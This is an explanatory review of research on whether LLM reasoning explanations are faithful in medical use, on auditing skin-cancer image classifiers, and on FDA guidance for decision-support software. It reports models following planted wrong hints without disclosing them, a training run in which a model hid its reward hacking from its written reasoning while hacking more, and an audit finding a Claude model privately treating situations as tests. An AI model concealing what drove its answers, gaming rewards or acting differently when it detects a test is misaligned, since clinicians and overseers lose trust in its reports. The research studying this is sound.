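The hint test comes from general research on LLMs. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the order. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt. When it swayed the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in its summary of that work that explanations omitting the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

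In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues brought such tests to medicine. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy with no hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed wrong hint | Mentioned wrong hint |
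|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint stated outright which option was correct, so systems trained to follow instructions unsurprisingly followed it. The explanations are more worrying, because when ChatGPT-5 switched to the wrong answer, on 72 of the 100 questions, it gave only medical arguments. Claude mentioned the hint more often, but it followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it. The researchers searched the text for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions.

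Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the older option-order test, which had almost no effect. The models wrongly picked the favoured position in only 1% to 2% of cases. A model affected by one irrelevant influence may therefore be almost unaffected by another.

In a clinic, the most likely hint is the diagnosis the doctor already suspects, which influenced the AI's list of diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If explanations leave out that influence as often as they left out these hints, the doctor will not learn of it from the explanation.

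### Removing a stated reason

In the removal test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to give up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed after only 10% to 12% of removals, which they took as a sign that most of the stated reasons had not driven the answer.

They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but in all three models removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. After a removal, ChatGPT-5 corrected 31% of its wrong answers and lost only 5% of its right ones, but it started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. On average, then, a removal spoiled about 4.6 right answers and corrected about 2.5 wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Jiang and colleagues, who consider this the closest existing test of faithfulness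 in clinical reasoning, say in their review that removals helped about as often as they harmed, which the counts do not support.

In September 2026, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the removal test into a score. They gave six LLMs 150 questions from the same exam collection and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The causal faithfulness score is

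score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium in early pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what further tests would most likely find. It chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, and gave DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as its reason.

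| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Counts as a real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual physical features | Unchanged | No |
| Heart defects | Changed | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five concepts count, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two post-hoc rationalisations.

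The example shows how hard the score is to interpret. Lithium in pregnancy is associated with a defect of the tricuspid valve, and one of the wrong options describes such a defect. A careful doctor might mention the lithium only to dismiss it, in which case removing it should not change the answer. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's diagnosis, and low parathyroid function is nearly the answer itself. Neither is a finding in the case, and the example does not show what words the researchers deleted to remove them. Of the three findings that do come from the case, only the heart defects changed the answer when removed, which would give a score of one in three.

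Across all questions, Bolla and colleagues report a mean score of 0.233, so removing a cited concept left the answer unchanged more than three-quarters of the time. The six models' separate scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 and averaged 0.25. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language.

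### What a low score can mean

A score of 0 does not show that a model's stated reasons weren't its real ones, because a model can use a finding without needing it. Suppose an LLM diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a raised white cell count and a shadow on the X-ray, and any two of these would have been enough. Removing any one finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the model scores 0 although it used all three. A doctor who reasoned the same way would also score 0.

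Exam questions often contain overlapping clues. In one question that Afolabi and colleagues reproduce, a baby boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair, and white blood cells containing large vacuoles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder that also causes pale skin and hair. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, about his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair alone probably rules out the other four options. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons mattered.

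Low figures also occur outside medicine. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from models' written solutions to math problems and found that at most 8.9% of steps were individually necessary.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) argues that overlap cannot explain the very lowest scores, but the argument reads an inequality backwards. It holds that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the share of necessary steps is at most 1/k. For one model that share was 0.1%, which the paper takes to imply at least 1,000 separate routes, an absurd number. The inequality in fact implies that k is at most 1,000, and k could be 2. With two sufficient routes, removing any step from one leaves the other intact, so no step is necessary and the share is zero.

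Scores can also be too high because LLMs often give different answers to the same question. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. Bolla and colleagues measured this variation by asking every question ten times, but they did not adjust their score for it. OpenBioLLM-8B, a small biomedical model, gave its most common answer in 73% of runs. A second run would therefore match the first at most 73% of the time on average, so at least 27% of answers should change even when nothing has been removed. The table shows the same calculation for each model, assuming that the removal tests used the same settings as the repeated runs.

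| Model | Answers expected to change with nothing removed | Answers that changed after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | at least 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | at least 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | at least 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | at least 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | at least 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | at least 27% | 28% |

Chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM-8B's score. It accounts for much less of MedGemma-27B's and DeepSeek-R1's scores, so removing the concepts probably did matter for those two models.

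This variation also offers a simpler explanation for the lower scores of correct answers. A model with high confidence in an answer tends to be right and to repeat that answer whatever the researchers remove, whereas a model that is guessing tends to be wrong and to change its answer after any edit, or even without one. Bolla and colleagues present a negative correlation between consistency and faithfulness (−0.466) as a warning that consistent models may be relying on stable shortcuts. That may be true, but the way the score works would produce a negative correlation anyway. Easy questions probably also contain more overlapping clues, so removing one is less likely to change the answer.

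They also found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap is weak evidence that the models agreed for unrelated reasons, because two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 13%. The comparison may have counted the same idea in different words as two concepts.

### Better controls

When researchers remove information from a question to see how a model's answer changes, they can also rerun the unaltered question to see how much the answer varies by chance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this outside medicine, with a model that predicted events from news articles. It removed one article at a time and compared the results with reruns of the 354 original prompts. Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the written reasoning (a correlation of 0.215).

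Overlap is less of a problem if researchers remove all the stated reasons together. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two LLMs read the protocols of 250 clinical trials, predicted whether each trial would be completed, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. For 37% of the protocols, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave exactly the same probability after all the passages it had quoted were removed. This is stronger evidence that the quoted passages were not its real reasons than an unchanged answer after one removal, but other passages in a long protocol may contain the same facts. In addition, 16% to 19% of the LLMs' quotations did not appear in the protocols, so in some cases there may have been little to remove.

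Another approach is to change a fact in the question and see whether the explanation reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 mostly small models this way on four sets of medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They altered patients' age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended acetazolamide.

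In 72.9% of such edits, the explanation did not mention the new fact and the answer did not change. The unchanged answers prove little, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The explanations are better evidence, but leaving out a fact is not always a fault. A doctor may also omit a patient's age when it makes no difference to the treatment. But an explanation that discusses acute illness when the question is about chronic illness misdescribes the patient, and a reader could notice this by comparing it with the question.

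Xu and colleagues also altered the written reasoning and had the models continue from it, but accuracy hardly changed. The models could still see the original question, so they may have solved it from scratch. Asking for an answer without step-by-step reasoning did not lower accuracy either, which suggests that many of these questions were too easy for the reasoning to matter.

### The dispute over step-by-step explanations

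Barez and colleagues argue in the November 2026 version of their paper that a step-by-step explanation does not, without further tests, explain a model's answer. They define a faithful explanation as one that names every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, though it need not report every calculation. They cite the hint experiments as evidence that models omit such factors. They also cite cases in which a model makes an error in its written steps but still reaches the right result.

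They also cite research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues think such gaps between explanation and computation are hard to avoid, because an LLM works along many parallel routes and a written explanation can follow only one.

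One paper raises the concern that researchers ignore the risk that a model's stated reasons aren't its real ones. It used an LLM to classify 1,000 recent papers that used step-by-step reasoning, with manual checks of the results in high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their own experiments, mostly with small models and general-knowledge questions, the test labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so the reasoning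 had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

To measure this contribution, they gave a model the original question, with no hint, together with reasoning that it had written when it did see the hint. They compared

P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint)

with

P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written without it).

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the first probability was higher for all three small models tested. The hint worked partly by changing the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

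Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor's opinion at least once in close to 90% of cases, while the others stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, more attempts hardly increased the small models' mentions of it. An automatic judge decided what counted as a mention, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots test on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

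The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that an LLM's written reasoning is always faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that it can contribute to an answer. They differ over how much it matters when the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Suppose a doctor types that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and the LLM responds with reasoning that focuses on the shadow in the lung and leaves out the patient's recent surgery. That reasoning may have led to the diagnosis, as Zaman and Srivastava would point out. But the doctor will read only one response, and it does not tell her why the LLM focused on the shadow, even if a 16th attempt might. She needs to know why to judge whether the LLM's opinion is independent of her colleague's.

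*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, found that a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict what it will do in similar cases. This held for every model tested, and for the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. An explanation can therefore be informative about a model and still leave out something that affected its answer.

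### Models released since mid-2026

No one seems to have published a medical test of this kind for the leading models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence comes from the developers' own general tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews these through mid-October and recommends a set of tests, because a hint test, a removal test and a test that rewords the reasoning each detect a different kind of failure. None of the three leading developers reports a full set.

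OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. OpenAI also found the model much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That would make it easier for the model to hide something, but it does not show that the model does so. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent Claude models, but less in the more powerful ones. Google does not regularly include such tests in its safety reports, although it found that, after accounting for length, Gemini 4 Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning.

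These results give no reason to assume that the problem is solved in newer models, and they do not show how often it occurs in medicine. They also concern the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A clinician may see only a summary of that reasoning, or a separate explanation written for the user, because developers have reasons not to release the full text. For instance, competitors could train their own models on it.

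### What a doctor can still use

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay readers rate the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. On a scale of 1 to 5, the physicians scored medical accuracy at 4.03 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. Their scores for logical consistency were almost identical across the models (4.02 to 4.10), and lay readers' trust also varied little (3.83 to 3.98). Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but there was no such link for ChatGPT-5 (0.03). They also found ChatGPT-5's more accurate answers harder to understand.

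These correlations are rough because there were so few raters, but the physicians' scores show how an answer can be less accurate without seeming less logical. The ratings measure plausibility and medical quality, since the physicians could not know what had produced the answers, but Afolabi and colleagues describe the ratings as measures of faithfulness.

Medical quality alone can make an explanation useful for a single decision, as Fok and Weld argued. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge, which a doctor can check. In the case of the newborn, an explanation that connects the heart defect and cleft palate with DiGeorge syndrome gives the doctor a reason to measure the baby's calcium and order a genetic test. The results will support or contradict the diagnosis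 regardless of how the LLM arrived at it.

Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations can also lead to over-trust and hide systematic errors. A doctor treating a patient risks assuming that the answer depends on the stated reasons. If she discovers that the raised white cell count in an explanation came from last year's admission, she cannot assume that the LLM would have answered differently without it, or that the remaining findings are enough to support the diagnosis. She has to judge that herself. Factors the explanation leaves out may also have influenced the answer, especially a diagnosis she typed into the prompt.

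## Explanations for auditors: what skin-cancer classifiers rely on

A doctor who finds last year's white cell count in an LLM's explanation cannot tell whether the LLM would have answered differently without it. An auditor, who may work for a developer, a hospital, a regulator or a university, can test this by deleting the count from hundreds of records, running the LLM again and measuring how often the answer changes.

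| | Clinician with a patient | Auditor of a system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One | Hundreds or thousands |
| Right answer | Unknown at the time of the decision | Usually on record, for example from a biopsy |
| Inputs | The patient's data as they are | Free to alter and run again |
| Time | Minutes | Weeks or months |
| Power | Accept or reject one piece of advice | Reject, restrict or repair the system |
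| Question | Is this advice right for this patient? | What does the system rely on, and where will it fail? |

The auditor needs to know which features the system responds to, including those with no medical meaning, such as the tint of a photograph. The doctor can ask the woman with the knee replacement whether her calf is sore, but an auditor has only the written record.

### A shortcut across 1,000 records

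One of the biased X-ray models in the Michigan trial rated pneumonia as highly likely for any patient aged 80 or over. Suppose an auditor tests a similar classifier on 1,000 past patients whose records include a confirmed diagnosis.

| | Under 80 (800 patients) | 80 or over (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 240 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 192 (80%) | 60 (100%) |
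| Patients without pneumonia | 560 | 140 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 56 (10%) | 126 (90%) |
| Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 192 of 248 (77%) | 60 of 186 (32%) |

The classifier is right about 770 of the 1,000 patients. A doctor with one 84-year-old patient sees a flag that looks like any other, but it is almost useless because 32% of the older patients with a flag have pneumonia, compared with 30% of all older patients. If she later learns that the flag was wrong, she has little reason to be surprised, because the classifier is wrong about 23% of patients. The auditor can sort the records by age and see that the false-alarm rate is 10% for younger patients and 90% for older ones.

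The error rates alone do not prove that the classifier uses age. Older patients more often have heart failure, and the fluid it causes in the lungs can look like pneumonia on an X-ray, so a classifier that doesn't use age could produce a similar pattern of errors. If the system takes the patient's age as a typed number, the auditor can change only that number, from 84 to 64, and run it again. This test isn't possible when the X-ray is the only input, because the signs of age are in the bones.

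### Redrawing a mole until the verdict changes

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a generative AI model to redraw a picture of a mole until a classifier's output changed. The redrawn picture is called a counterfactual image because it shows how the mole would have had to look to get a different result. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

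Let f(x) be the classifier's score for picture x, from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). The researchers divided the scores into ten bands, numbered 0 to 9. The generative model G takes a picture and a target band c, and its training pushes it to meet three conditions:

- The new picture looks like a real picture of skin.
- Its score is near the middle of the target band, so f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05.
- The change is reversible. If the original picture was in band c and the model has moved it to band c′, moving it back gives roughly the original, so G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x.

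For a mole that scores 0.72, for example, the researchers could ask for a version in band 1, which should score about 0.15. The third condition keeps the model from drawing a completely different mole.

An earlier version of this method could have misled an auditor. It tested the realism of each new picture by comparing it with real pictures that had similar scores. If pictures of melanomas often included a ruler but the classifier ignored rulers, the generative model would still learn to draw rulers in its malignant pictures, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier used them. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared new pictures with all real pictures, so the generative model was no longer trained to add rulers.

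They also had the model draw both a benign and a malignant version of each mole, and compared the two with each other rather than with the original. If the model slightly blurred every image it drew, both versions would be blurred and nobody would mistake the blur for a sign of cancer.

Two dermatologists then described the differences within each pair, without knowing which classifier it came from or which version was the malignant one. They first chose the picture that looked more like a melanoma, then listed everything that differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to. The analysis used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. With five classifiers,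 this made 960 pairs. Each set of 20 took about half an hour, so each dermatologist must have spent around 24 hours on them. The researchers also trained ten generative models, one for each classifier and type of picture, and each took between a week and a month.

### Sound features and shortcuts

Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), came from phone apps for the general public. ModelDerm 2018 was an academic classifier, and a later version had been approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a famous classifier whose developers had reported dermatologist-level performance. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

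| Feature in the picture | Effect on the classifiers | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | More malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
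| Pinker picture | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |
| Visible grooves in the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in photographs | No |

The darkness of the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, so the classifiers used real signs of melanoma. But one phone app could alarm a user by rating a mole as more dangerous because the light was pink, and a different app could reassure a user in the same light.

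Some features in the lower half of the table are not clearly shortcuts. Hair and skin grooves can indicate where on the body a mole is, and grooves also carry some information about age and sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. The tint of the picture is much harder to defend, since it mostly depends on the lighting and the camera. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests that a classifier could learn to associate hair with cancer if many of the melanomas in its training pictures happened to be on hairy skin. That would fit some of the photographs. In the dermoscopic images, however, hair usually made the verdict more benign, so a similar explanation would require hair to have been more common around benign moles in the training pictures.

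Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying of these features. All five classifiers responded to it, and it appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generative models could not separate skin colour from lighting, so the audit does not show which raised the scores. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

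A heat map would not have revealed most of this, because it shows only which parts of an image influenced the classifier. The mole's darkness, number of colours and pigment network are all features of the same area, and a pink tint covers the whole picture.

Counterfactual images also helped the researchers sort errors by their cause. Scanoma classified one benign mole as malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists among the researchers said they would have biopsied it. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version that it classified as malignant was lighter, redder and less hairy. Dermatologists usually treat a darker mole as more suspicious, so this error suggests a fault in the classifier. A developer who learns of such a fault can retrain the classifier before more patients use it.

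### Checking the audit

The best way to check a finding is to change one feature and nothing else. Software cannot reliably add an irregular pigment network to a mole without altering other things, but it can shift the colour of a whole image. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and measured how the classifiers' scores changed. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's scores more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to change the classification of a borderline mole.

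This is strong evidence for the finding about colour and moderate evidence for the method. The findings about hair and skin grooves were not tested this way, so they depend on the generative models having altered only what mattered to the classifiers.

How often dermatologists noted a feature also does not measure how strongly it affected a classifier. A subtle change can have a large effect and still escape notice, and a feature that is rare in the pictures will rarely appear in the results. The researchers kept a picture only if the redrawn versions looked realistic for all five classifiers, so the findings may not hold for pictures that are hard to redraw. The dermatologists could report only what they could see and describe, so they would probably have missed a classifier's response to a faint pixel pattern left by one brand of camera.

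Auditors also need access to the models. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two commercial classifiers from the apps' installation files, but other developers refused to share their models, including the later version of ModelDerm. The results therefore cover only classifiers from 2023 or earlier, some of which are copies.

The dermatologists were first asked which picture looked more like a melanoma. Scanoma's answers matched theirs more closely than any other classifier's did, on both types of picture, but other classifiers were better at telling melanomas from harmless moles. An auditor who approved the classifier that seemed to reason most like a dermatologist would therefore not have chosen the most accurate one.

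### Are clinicians owed reasons?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are a poor basis for decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing systems rigorously, on data from where they were developed and from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. MIT News, summarising a *Fortune* article, quotes researchers including Ghassemi as saying that explanation techniques can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable or superficial for individual decisions.

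This difference makes sense if the errors in explanations are partly random. A method whose explanations are wrong a third of the time is unreliable for one patient, but over several hundred patients the random errors should largely cancel out while a real shortcut keeps appearing. DeGrave and colleagues had to correct the earlier version of their method because errors that occur in every explanation do not cancel out.

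*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which three neural networks classified brain scans, each with an accuracy of more than 82%. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, then estimated which regions of the brain had mattered to each network's classifications. It highlighted some regions for all three networks, but also different ones for each. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have described some of the networks wrongly, since it only approximates a network with a simpler model. A doctor looking at one scan cannot tell which is the case, but an auditor could blank out the highlighted regions in many scans and see which network's answers changed.

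According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues say post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding". In their view, people believe they understand the system better, but the explanation reveals little about how it works.

Supporters of explanations reply that a clinician who receives only an answer cannot make an informed decision. As Hildt describes this position, the clinician must either rely on the system or ignore it, yet remains accountable for the result. A doctor who refuses a patient treatment also owes that patient a reason beyond the computer's advice. Some also argue that a less accurate system can do patients more good if clinicians understand it well enough to use it properly.

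Hildt describes an AI system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests without explaining its alerts. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked alone. Amann and colleagues, whom Hildt cites, suggest that explanations could have made the dispatchers more willing to follow the alerts. They might have, but the system's alerts were false more often than the dispatchers' own, so if explanations had only persuaded dispatchers, more ambulances would also have gone to people who did not need them. Hildt notes that no study has established why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts.

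Ghassemi and colleagues' objections to explanations are much weaker for simple models, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds a few points for each symptom. The explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot be unfaithful, and a doctor can see that the score does not include recent surgery. But nobody has a similarly short calculation for reading an X-ray or answering a free-text question.

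Even if clinicians are owed reasons for the advice of more complex systems, the available explanations may not be good ones. Clinicians could instead receive audit results. A dermatologist who knows that a classifier rates pinker pictures as more malignant can retake a picture in neutral light. A heat map of one mole would not prompt her to do that.

Testing without explanations can also reveal a lot. DeGrave and colleagues tested all five classifiers on 282 pictures that were not in their training data and covered a wide range of skin tones. None did well. The pictures were probably harder than average, because doctors had thought the moles suspicious enough to biopsy, but the results still raised doubts about the classifiers. The test could not show a developer what to repair, or show a clinic that a new camera with a different colour balance might change the verdicts.

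### When an LLM's reasoning leaves out the problem

Unlike image classifiers, LLMs produce written reasoning, so auditors can search thousands of step-by-step explanations for signs of a fault, as well as run the hint and removal tests. The search works only if the reasoning keeps mentioning the fault, and training can remove those mentions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose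 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and hacking rose by 26%, to 1,260. An auditor who read all the reasoning would have found 888 hacks at the start and about 801 at the end, so hacking would have seemed to fall by about 10%. An auditor who only counted hacking terms would have seen an even larger apparent drop. In a comparable run where training no longer took the written reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

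A medical developer could make the same mistake, although the run did not involve medicine. Suppose an LLM tends to repeat the diagnosis that the doctor typed into the prompt, and its developer penalises reasoning that openly defers to the doctor. The LLM might learn to leave the deference out of its reasoning but still repeat the diagnosis. An auditor would catch this by changing the doctor's diagnosis and running the cases again.

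### Reading a model's internal activity

Auditors with full access to an LLM can also examine the numbers it computes while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a way to turn those numbers into text. They make two copies of the LLM. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the original LLM, called an activation, and writes a description of it. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when

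activation ≈ reconstruct(describe(activation)).

A description that captures more of what the numbers represent should allow a better reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this anywhere, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass an audit of 1,000 records and still fail with real patients.

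The method also picked up characteristics of users that the LLM could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. Someone auditing a medical LLM could look for traits like these in its activity as it processes a patient's notes. Finding a trait there would show only that it was represented in the LLM. The auditor would have to alter the trait in the notes and compare the answers to learn whether it changed the advice.

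The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, so the two copies could come to use phrases that help rebuild the numbers without describing them truthfully. An auditor reading a fluent paragraph about what an LLM was "thinking" is then in much the same position as the doctor reading a fluent paragraph about pneumonia.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of LLMs, worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this concern as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly.

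The same worry is one reason the team has moved from trying to explain a model completely to safety work with quicker results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Medical auditors are therefore unlikely to get a full account of how an LLM reaches a diagnosis any time soon. But they can use descriptions of the LLM's activity to decide which details in the records to alter, then run the altered records to see whether those details affect the diagnosis.

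## What United States and European law expects of explanations

A doctor can check an AI system's advice only with the information its developer gives her, and both the United States and the European Union have rules about that information. In the United States, software that lets a professional check its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. In the EU, software that recommends treatments is generally regulated as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system, and helping users interpret its output is one of the developer's many duties.

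### The Cures Act test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
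2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's notes, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

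Software that classifies X-rays or skin images fails the first criterion, so it remains under device regulation however good its heat maps are. An LLM that reads the radiologist's written report instead of the X-ray can still qualify for the exemption. The third criterion covers only software that advises professionals, so software that advises patients cannot qualify.

The fourth criterion is about the software's purpose, so a developer may be able to meet it without showing that professionals catch wrong recommendations. FDA's guidance says some developers may need to run usability tests. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that software meets the criterion.

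### What FDA wants clinicians to see

FDA published its interpretation of the criteria in September 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods that make independent review possible. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends giving the professional:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
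- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

The FDA expects this even when the software is complex or proprietary. The account of development and testing is similar to what an auditor would ask for. A doctor could learn from it that nobody tested the software on patients over 80, but she could seldom use it to tell that a particular recommendation is wrong. The information about the patient is more useful for spotting such errors.

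In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's data match their criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression fails because the doctor cannot open the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient.

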